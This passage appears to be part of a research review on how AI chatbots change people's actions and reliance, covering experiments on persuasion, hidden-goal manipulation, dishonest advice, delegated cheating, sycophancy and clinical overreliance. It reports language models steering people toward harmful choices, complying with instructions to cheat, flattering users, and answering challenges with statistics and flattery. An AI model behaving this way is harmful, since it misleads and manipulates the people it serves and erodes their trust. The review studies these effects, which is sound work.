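Tappin and his co-authors offer an explanation that political scientists have long used for campaigns. Persuasion changes the minds of people who disagree, and mobilization gets people who already agree to act. When they divided participants by initial support, they found that attitudes changed mainly among people who weren't yet supporters, while signing rose mainly among people who were.

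One chatbot can change attitudes more than another and still lead fewer people to act. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 doubters rate a petition 3 out of 7 and 50 supporters rate it 6. Without any persuasion, 20 of the supporters sign. The first chatbot gives the doubters good arguments and moves them to 4, which raises the group's average rating by half a point. None of the doubters sign, but the chatbot prompts 5 more supporters to do so. The second chatbot changes nobody's rating but helps the supporters decide to sign now, and 20 more of them do. A study of attitudes would rank the first chatbot as more powerful, even though the second added four times as many signatures.

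The researchers checked a simpler explanation, that supporters had little room to move up a seven-point scale, and found that it didn't account for the pattern. But they describe the analysis as exploratory, so the earlier explanation still needs a test planned in advance. They also offered the petition right after the conversation. Someone who has just changed sides may need longer to act on the new view, and a study that ends within minutes would miss that action.

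If this account is right, a study that measures only attitudes can miss much of a chatbot's effect. A chatbot could bring many people who already agree with a cause to a street protest without changing anyone's mind.

### Choices steered by a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines harmful choices. In the study, 233 people discussed imaginary problems with GPT-4o. Some helped an invented shopper choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and a clothing website. Others considered how an invented person should handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

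Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products were a likely scam, one that exceeded the shopper's budget and needs, and a cheap one with hidden subscription costs. The harmful ways of coping were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked with the AI for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the AI. The neutral version was designed to help. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of steering people to a particular harmful option, and its instructions awarded 100 points if they chose it, 50 if they chose another harmful option and none if they chose the good one. The third version had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three had access to the participant's personality scores.

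The table gives the share of cases in which a participant's top choice moved from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

| | Neutral AI | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract and table give different financial figures. The abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral AI and 62.3% for the AI with a hidden goal, a gap of about 27 points instead of 33. The table is probably right, because its numbers match both the effect size and the overall financial average that the paper reports.

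Each participant answered three problems, so the 699 answers contain less information than answers from 699 different people would. Even if each person counted only once, with about 39 people per group, both gaps in the table between the neutral AI and the AI with the hidden goal would still be around three times their standard error.

Giving the AI the list of tactics as well as the hidden goal did not measurably increase these rates. Similarly, Google DeepMind's instruction to manipulate added little to the effect of a hidden goal. Most people in the manipulated groups called the AI helpful. In the financial problems, 13% of people whose AI had only the hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose AI also had the tactics.

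Nobody in this experiment bought anything or had to live with the advice, although the title mentions "decision-making." The products had no brand names, the problems belonged to someone else, and participants lost nothing by choosing badly. They may have let the AI decide questions they would have thought about harder with their own money at stake. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with current physical or mental illnesses to protect them, and some of those people might have been easier to manipulate.

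### Advice to lie for money

Economists measure dishonesty with a task in which people can profit from lying. Each participant rolls a die in private and reports the result, and a higher number earns more money. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports from a large group would average about 3.5, so a higher average shows how much the group exaggerated.

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) used this task with 1,817 people. The researchers paid one participant in ten £0.50 for each point reported, up to £3. Before rolling, most participants read short advice that encouraged either honesty or lying, while a baseline group read none. Some of the advice was written by people who had been offered a bonus if it was effective. The rest came from GPT-J, a small open-source language model that the researchers had trained on the human texts.

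| Advice, source not disclosed | Average report |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 |

The AI's dishonest advice raised the average report by 0.61 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.89). The researchers call this a 15% increase, but that percentage is relative to the whole report, most of which would remain if everyone were honest. The advice more than doubled the average exaggeration, from 0.48 without advice to 1.09 with it.

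Telling participants that an AI had written the advice made no difference, and their average report was 4.61. Honest advice also had no effect, whoever wrote it. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), an earlier experiment by the same team, found the same pattern. Dishonest advice raised the average report from 4.22 to 4.99, and honest advice didn't change it.

Leib and colleagues think that people tempted to lie look for a justification and that advice supplies one. Participants who had read dishonest advice rated lying as more common and more justifiable than those who had read honest advice. The justifiability ratings were 41 and 28 on a scale from 0 to 100. Because participants gave these ratings after reporting their roll, it is unclear whether their beliefs changed their actions or the reverse. Someone who has just lied has a reason to decide that lying is acceptable.

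### Letting a machine do the lying

People's behavior can also change when nobody tries to persuade them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed 597 Americans the same ten die rolls on a screen and paid them 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and the biggest possible lie earned 60.

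The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple computer program report for them. Those who used the program gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 2, report 6" | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
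| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people find it morally harder to lie when they have to order the lie explicitly. Someone who writes the rule "if 2, report 6" has to recognize that she is ordering a lie, while turning a dial toward profit lets her leave the details to the machine. The study was not designed to change what participants thought about honesty.

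The drop may partly reflect careless choices, because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest. A participant who chose at random would be counted as honest about 14% of the time, which is close to the observed figure. The researchers report that their main findings also held for the amounts reported, but the dial couldn't be set to report less than the true total, so careless choices would raise that measure too. The 25% who wrote dishonest rules are harder to explain by carelessness.

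A second experiment with 801 people made delegation optional, and about half chose it. Honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment. But these rates cover only people who chose to delegate, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike, and the first experiment is better evidence of cause and effect.

#### Who carries out the order

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. Participants said they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, and they didn't ask the AI for significantly more cheating than the human. Many human agents told to cheat as much as possible refused and reported honestly, even though the researchers had offered to pay them for following instructions. The four language models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed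 such instructions 79% to 98% of the time.

The team repeated the test with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. The Red Cross received 35% of the declared amount as tax, so lying took money from charity. Participants intended the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. In the two games, human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, while the models followed about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

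The amount of cheating depends on both the request and the response:

share of tasks with full cheating = share of people who ask for it × share of requests carried out

If 10% of people ask for full cheating, human agents who obey 40% of the time would cheat fully in 4% of tasks, and AI agents that obey 95% of the time would do so in 9.5%. Full cheating more than doubles, although the users are no more dishonest. A study that measured only the users' attitudes or requests would find no change. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Developers can check this by giving newer models the existing instructions, without recruiting anyone.

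### Flattery and the willingness to apologize

In the petition experiments, the conversations that changed attitudes most didn't produce the most signatures. But beliefs and intentions changed together in experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 Americans.

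In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read one AI-written reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the AI to endorse users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other to disapprove. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the difference in ratings between the flattering AI and the critical one.

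| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own past conflict (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Both effects were smaller when the conflict was real. People know more about their own disputes than about one they have just read about, and they have usually formed a view already. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the length of the exchange, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism. But it suggests that imagined dilemmas can overstate how much an AI would change people's intentions in their own lives.

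Even the third experiment's design may have made change more likely. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that they asked about ambiguous situations because beliefs could shift more easily there. They also chose conflicts with fairly low stakes to limit distress.

The experiments had no neutral group because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The numbers therefore measure the difference between the effects of endorsement and criticism. Flattery may have made people less willing to apologize, criticism may have made them more willing, or both.

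As an exploratory measure closer to behavior, Cheng and colleagues examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. With the critical AI, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% with the flattering one. Writing an apology takes more effort than ticking a box, but participants in the imagined disputes had nobody to send it to. For the real conflicts, the researchers measured what people were willing to do, not whether they later did it.

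### Real acts and small stakes

| Experiment | What participants did | Real or hypothetical | What they could gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and co-authors | Signed petitions and gave money | Real acts | Their name and email address, and up to a few pounds |
| Leib and colleagues | Reported a die roll | Real act | Up to £2.50, with one person in ten paid |
| Köbis and colleagues | Instructed a machine to report die rolls or income | Real acts | 25 cents in the die game, or the tax on a small income |
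| Sabour and colleagues | Rated options for an invented person | Hypothetical | Nothing |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined disputes | Rated their willingness to make amends | Hypothetical | Nothing |
| Cheng and colleagues, own conflicts | Rated their willingness to make amends | Intentions about a real conflict | Nothing during the study |

The experiments that measured real acts show that AI can change what people do as well as how they answer rating scales. It can do so by several routes, such as mobilizing supporters, supplying an excuse or making it easier to request a lie, and none of these requires a change of opinion about the subject. But the stakes were low. People who lie for 25 cents may refuse to falsify a tax return, where they would risk prosecution, or they may find the larger reward more tempting.

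Köbis and colleagues point out that die-roll cheating predicts conduct outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transportation. This is evidence that the task measures who tends to be dishonest. But an AI system that makes people cheat more at dice may not make them dodge more fares, because a treatment can affect one kind of dishonesty without affecting the other. To find out, researchers would have to randomize the advice and measure both behaviors.

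## How is reliance on AI advice measured?

Doctors ask AI systems for a diagnosis, investors ask them where to put their savings, and many people follow the advice. Doing so helps people when the advice is right and hurts them when it is wrong, so researchers who study reliance need to know both how far people follow the advice and whether they should have.

In most of these studies, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The influence of the advice is the change between the two answers, minus any change in a control group that answers twice without advice.

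### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, sees an AI's estimate of 160, and settles on 130. She has raised her estimate by 30, half of the 60-coin gap between her guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight would be negative if her final answer were below 100, and greater than 1 if it were above 160.

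| First estimate | Advice | Final estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 160 | 130 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 160 | 160 | 1 |
| 100 | 160 | 190 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 160 | 85 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 102 | 110 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 110 | Undefined |

The formula fails when the advice equals the first estimate, because it divides by zero. Those cases can matter, since advice that confirms an estimate may make someone more confident in it. When the advice is close to the first estimate, a small change in the person's answer can produce a huge value. People also sometimes move past the advice, which gives a value above 1, or away from it, which gives a value below 0. Researchers often drop such values or cap them at 0 and 1, and either choice can change the average. An average weight of 0.5 can also hide differences between people, since half may have adopted the advice completely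 while the rest ignored it.

A weight of 0.5 isn't good or bad in itself. If the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent and don't lean in either direction, the most accurate final estimates come from this weight:

best weight = person's error variance / (person's error variance + AI's error variance)

Variance here means the average squared error. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half as large as the person's, its variance is a quarter as large, and the best weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Someone who moved halfway toward the advice would be relying on the AI too little. If the AI's typical error were twice as large as the person's, the best weight would be 0.2, and someone who moved halfway would be relying on it too much.

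### Right-or-wrong decisions

Many decisions have no intermediate answer. For example, a person might decide whether each of 200 scans shows a tumor, seeing the AI's yes-or-no answer after each decision and then deciding again.

| Who is right at first | Decisions | What the person does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | Keeps her answer | 120 |
| Neither | 20 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
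| Only the AI | 40 | Switches in 28 | 28 |
| Only the person | 20 | Holds firm in 8 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | | 156 |

Alone, the person gets 140 decisions right, or 70%. The AI gets 160 right, or 80%. Together they get 156 right, or 78%.

To separate justified from unjustified reliance, researchers look only at the 60 cases in which the person and the AI disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Among the cases in which only the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Among those in which only the person was right, relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her own answer.

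relative AI reliance = 28 / 40 = 70%

relative self-reliance = 8 / 20 = 40%

Ideally, both would be 100%. The person in the example usually takes the AI's correct advice when her own answer is wrong, but she also gives up most of her right answers when the AI contradicts them.

A simpler measure is raw agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Here it is 90%, because 140 of her answers matched the advice before she saw it and she switched to match it in 40 more. But other people could have the same raw agreement with very different results.

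| | Good advice taken | Bad advice refused | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 40 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Person in the example | 28 of 40 | 8 of 20 | 90% | 78% |
| Worst possible | 20 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 90% | 70% |

Leaving out the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start doesn't solve the problem, because all three people also switch at the same rate, in 40 of the 60 disagreements.

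Counting how often people agree with an AI can overstate its influence on them. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI system that reads lung tissue. When the AI displayed a wrong diagnosis, their final diagnosis matched it in 93 of 120 observations. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologists had also been wrong without the AI, so it could have led them away from a correct diagnosis in only the other 12.

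Researchers also define types of reliance differently. According to a comparison in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one counts as "appropriate reliance" under one set of definitions and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

### How often to follow the AI, and when

In the example, the person seems to have relied on the AI both too little and too much. The pair scored 78% and the AI alone scored 80%, so she would have done better to follow it every time. But she also accepted 12 of its 20 wrong recommendations when she had been right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it.

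They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own, which is 40 / 60 = 67% in the example. They then compare four scores:

- *R₀* is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher.
- *R* is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who chooses between the two answers in each case.
- *Rᵐ* is the score of a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did, but picks the best cases in which to do it.
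- *B* is the score the person actually achieved with the AI.

From these they calculate two losses, as shares of the possible gain from combining the two:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose the scans contained enough information to show who was right in every disagreement. A rational decision-maker would follow the AI in the 40 cases where it was right and score 90%. The person also followed it 40 times, so Rᵐ is 90% too and the reliance loss is zero. The discrimination loss is (90 − 78) / (90 − 80) = 1.2, which is above 1 because the pair did worse than the AI alone. She followed the AI as often as she should have, but not always when it was right. Persuading her to trust it more could at best bring the pair up to the AI's 80%.

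If she had followed the AI in only 30 of the 60 disagreements, she could have reached at most 85%, even by choosing the best cases. The reliance loss would then be (90 − 85) / (90 − 80) = 0.5, meaning she would lose half the possible gain by following the AI too rarely.

The method's weak point is *R*, because nobody can always tell whether the person or the AI is right. Suppose the only clue is whether a scan is blurred. The AI is right in 32 of the 40 disagreements about blurred scans and in 8 of the 20 about clear ones. A rational decision-maker would follow the AI on the blurred scans and the person on the clear ones, and would score (120 + 32 + 12) / 200 = 82%. The possible gain over the AI alone is then 2 percentage points instead of 10. Researchers seldom know how much information their cases contain about who is right, so Guo and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for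 *R*.

Researchers applied a method for measuring reliance on AI to three earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better than they were that even a rational decision-maker would gain almost nothing from the human opinion. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. In another, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI of similar accuracy. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People followed it more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

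### What asking for a first answer changes

The two-step task can change the behavior it is meant to measure, because people who answer first have already thought about the question and may want to stand by their answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people overrelied on AI less often when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. A study that collects a first answer may therefore find less overreliance than there would be in an office where the AI's answer appears immediately.

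In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, Fogliato and colleagues asked participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. One group made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and the other saw the AI's prediction along with the question. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. But Guo and colleagues found that a rational decision-maker could have scored higher in one group than in the other, so similar accuracy doesn't mean that both groups used the AI equally well.

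Researchers can do without a first answer if they randomize the advice instead. They show some participants a recommendation for option A and others, with the same case, a recommendation for option B:

influence = share who choose A when the AI recommends A − share who choose A when it recommends B

If 70% of doctors diagnose pneumonia when the AI recommends that diagnosis and 30% do when it recommends heart failure, the influence of the advice is 40 percentage points. But researchers can't tell from this difference which doctors changed their minds.

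### Doctors who see wrong advice

Randomizing the advice also separates its effect from the difficulty of the case. AI systems tend to make mistakes on difficult cases, where people also make mistakes, so a simple comparison of decisions after good and bad advice mixes the two. For this reason, and because natural mistakes may be too rare to study, many researchers plant errors in the advice. The best designs randomly assign who sees them.

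In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the first 10 suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

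Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a similar trial with a language model. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and criticize its output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a random half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

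*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% for doctors given error-free advice and 73.3% for doctors given flawed advice in three cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole gap came from those three cases, it was about 28 points in them.

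This is good evidence that the quality of the advice matters even to doctors with training. But every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show that doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. The gap combines the harm done by wrong advice with the missing help of right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that wrong AI support lowered accuracy below an unaided baseline in an experiment with 223 health professionals.

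The average loss also depends on how many errors the researchers plant. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases instead of half, the same loss per flawed case would lower the average score by 1.4 points instead of 14. However, doctors might check a usually reliable system less carefully, and each mistake would then lower their scores more.

#### The AI's own mistakes

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured reliance using an AI system's own mistakes. The system answered questions about skin disease and cited medical sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, saw the system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported the answer, and answered again. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

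The physicians accepted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where only the system was right, and rejected wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where only they were right. Both rates depended on the citations.

| | A citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Took correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

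Chanda and colleagues conclude that apparent support for the AI's answer helps physicians correct their own mistakes but also makes them less likely to resist the AI's mistakes. However, the bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign citations at random. Physicians who already doubt their own answers may be more inclined to see support for the AI's. To measure the effect of citations, researchers would have to show the same answer with and without them.

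### Do people and AI do better together?

A hospital choosing an AI system needs to know how much harm a wrong answer does, whether doctors with AI outperform doctors alone, and whether they outperform the AI alone. The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) answered the last two questions for the older literature by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

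The results are given as Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is demanding, and it is slightly unfair because researchers who pick the better performer after seeing the scores will sometimes pick the one that got lucky.

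When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study that used the same procedure for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

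People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). The estimate for creating something, such as a text or an image, was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it rested on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

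Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the same pattern appears with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the numbers, and they plan to keep the analysis up to date the same way. The first published version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

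The second estimate uses only the 171 of 1,955 results (9%) from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and these may be unusual within the literature. The agents may also have misread some papers. The three researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage themselves, but they call this a sanity check rather than a formal test.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources only, a difference that could be due to chance. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Since the physicians with access to the model gained little from it, their main problem was probably that they relied on it too little.

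Later results have been more favorable to combining physicians with AI. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarized in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians consulted AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Both approaches worked better than conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

### Remedies

#### Explanations and forced reflection

In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations of an AI's reasoning made no significant difference on average, although many developers had hoped they would help people spot its mistakes. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes an experiment in which explanations affected how often people took correct advice but had no significant effect on how often they resisted wrong advice. In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarizes, biased recommendations lowered clinicians'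 accuracy, and visual explanations didn't restore it.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer takes much less effort than solving the problem alone. This is true of a crossword solution but usually not of a difficult diagnosis. Forced reflection, such as having to decide first, instead makes people do some of the work before they can defer to the AI.

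The form of the advice may matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians who saw the model's standard output scored 5.0 points higher than physicians without AI. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher, but both differences could be due to chance.

Asking an AI to defend its answer may be a poor way of checking it. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem. When they questioned its recommendations, the model tended to respond with more statistics, then apologies and flattery, while repeating its original conclusion. The researchers didn't assign any consultants to receive a different kind of response, so the study doesn't show how much these responses changed the consultants' decisions.

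#### Stated uncertainty

A warning about a particular answer has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) repeated their earlier design with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians, each of whom received six recommendations, three of them flawed. Half the physicians also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, yellow or red light, averaged from three other language models. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

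The researchers call this a nudge, but the lights also gave the physicians new information about which answers were likely to be wrong. Because the researchers tested both signals together, the trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure helped at all. The method also works only if the other models detect the mistake. They may detect errors that researchers plant in one model's answer more easily than errors that all the models tend to make.

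#### Feedback

Participants in most experiments never learn whether the AI was right, so they can't find out when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 questions with no practice, and only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each question.

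| | Explanations | All results |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | +0.30 | +0.12 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.17 |

The table shows *g* for the combination compared with the better of the person and the AI. With explanations, *g* is about 0.60 higher when there is feedback than when there isn't (interval 0 to 0.94). The estimate with both explanations and feedback comes from only 24 results, and Berger and colleagues acknowledge that these studies may also differ in other ways that help people. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that people are incapable of using AI advice well. Berger and colleagues also cite a related argument by Hullman and colleagues that many experiments give participants too little information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer.

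### Following personal advice

Most advice that people get from chatbots can't be marked right or wrong. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 people, a representative sample of the British population. Participants in the main groups talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

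In the main groups, 75.6% of participants reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobbies group. The researchers also randomly varied the chatbot's instructions and whether it had personal information about the participant. Only the personal information made a reliable difference, raising the share who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even when a language model had rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% of people reported following it.

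The 16-point gap is between the group that received advice about personal problems and the group that received advice about hobbies. It doesn't measure how much the AI changed people's lives, because nobody recorded what they would have done without the advice. Someone the chatbot advised to exercise more may already have planned to. People also reported their own behavior, so some may have said they followed advice because they thought the researchers expected it.

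Luettgau and colleagues worry that people didn't rely less on the AI when more was at stake. That would be a mistake if the AI's advice was worse when the stakes were higher, but the trial gives little sign that it was. The researchers judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before participants saw them. Participants readily followed advice that was mostly sound, so the trial can't show how many would have followed bad advice.

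Right after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than people who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the chatbot's advice reported better wellbeing than those who didn't, and this was equally true in both groups. People with more energy for change may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Because both groups talked with an AI, the trial doesn't show whether talking with one is better than not talking at all.

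### Aversion and appreciation

In some early experiments, people rejected an algorithm's advice, particularly after they had seen it make a mistake. Psychologists called this algorithm aversion. In other experiments, people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person, which became known as algorithm appreciation.

Luettgau and colleagues report no sign of aversion to AI advice, but their trial had no human adviser, so people might have followed a person's advice even more readily. Experiments that change only the advice's label are a better test. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Gaube and colleagues in which people had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. In the die-roll experiment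 by Leib and colleagues, dishonest advice also worked equally well whether or not people knew that an AI had written it.

The quality of the advice may matter more than its source. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified. This fits the evidence that physicians resisted wrong answers least when the citations looked convincing.

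Aversion and overreliance can also occur in the same people. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study rejected about 36% of the correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes, and they gave up about 35% of their right answers when the system contradicted them. A measure of their average trust in the system would not show either problem.

Older research found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it fail. That finding may also be compatible with the recent trials, because participants in many recent experiments got no feedback and so had little chance to see the AI fail. People might become more wary of a chatbot after seeing its errors, or they might learn which of its answers to trust. Researchers could find out by giving feedback to a random half of their participants, but Berger and colleagues found that none of the 74 papers had done so.

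## How long do effects last, and what does repeated use do?

Most of the experiments described so far measured people within minutes of one conversation. Those effects may fade, and months of daily conversations may have effects that one conversation can't. Researchers test whether effects fade by contacting participants again later, and they study repeated use by assigning people to use an AI system for weeks.

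### After a single conversation

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had talked with an AI or a human persuader in their experiments on expert persuaders. Of the 4,055 participants in the three experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 rated their attitudes again at least 5 months after the conversation, and typically 10 months after. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with a neutral chat.

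| | Right after | 5 to 10 months later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Most, but not all, of the AI's effect had faded. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (interval 0.5 to 2.4). The researchers argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please the experimenter could not easily explain an effect lasting months.

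The AI retained 14% of its initial effect and the human persuaders retained 5%, but these shares don't prove that AI persuasion lasts longer. The human persuaders' remaining effect could be as large as 1.9 points, or 26% of their initial effect. The AI's higher share is still a little surprising, because its long, fast messages gave people less time to think of objections, and attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up.

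About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, its participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 points on the day of the experiment to 1.4 points (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so at most about a third of it lasted. This fading matters less when the goal is a single action. A charity keeps the money people gave the first time, and a campaign that wants a signature or a vote needs its effect to last only until the person acts.

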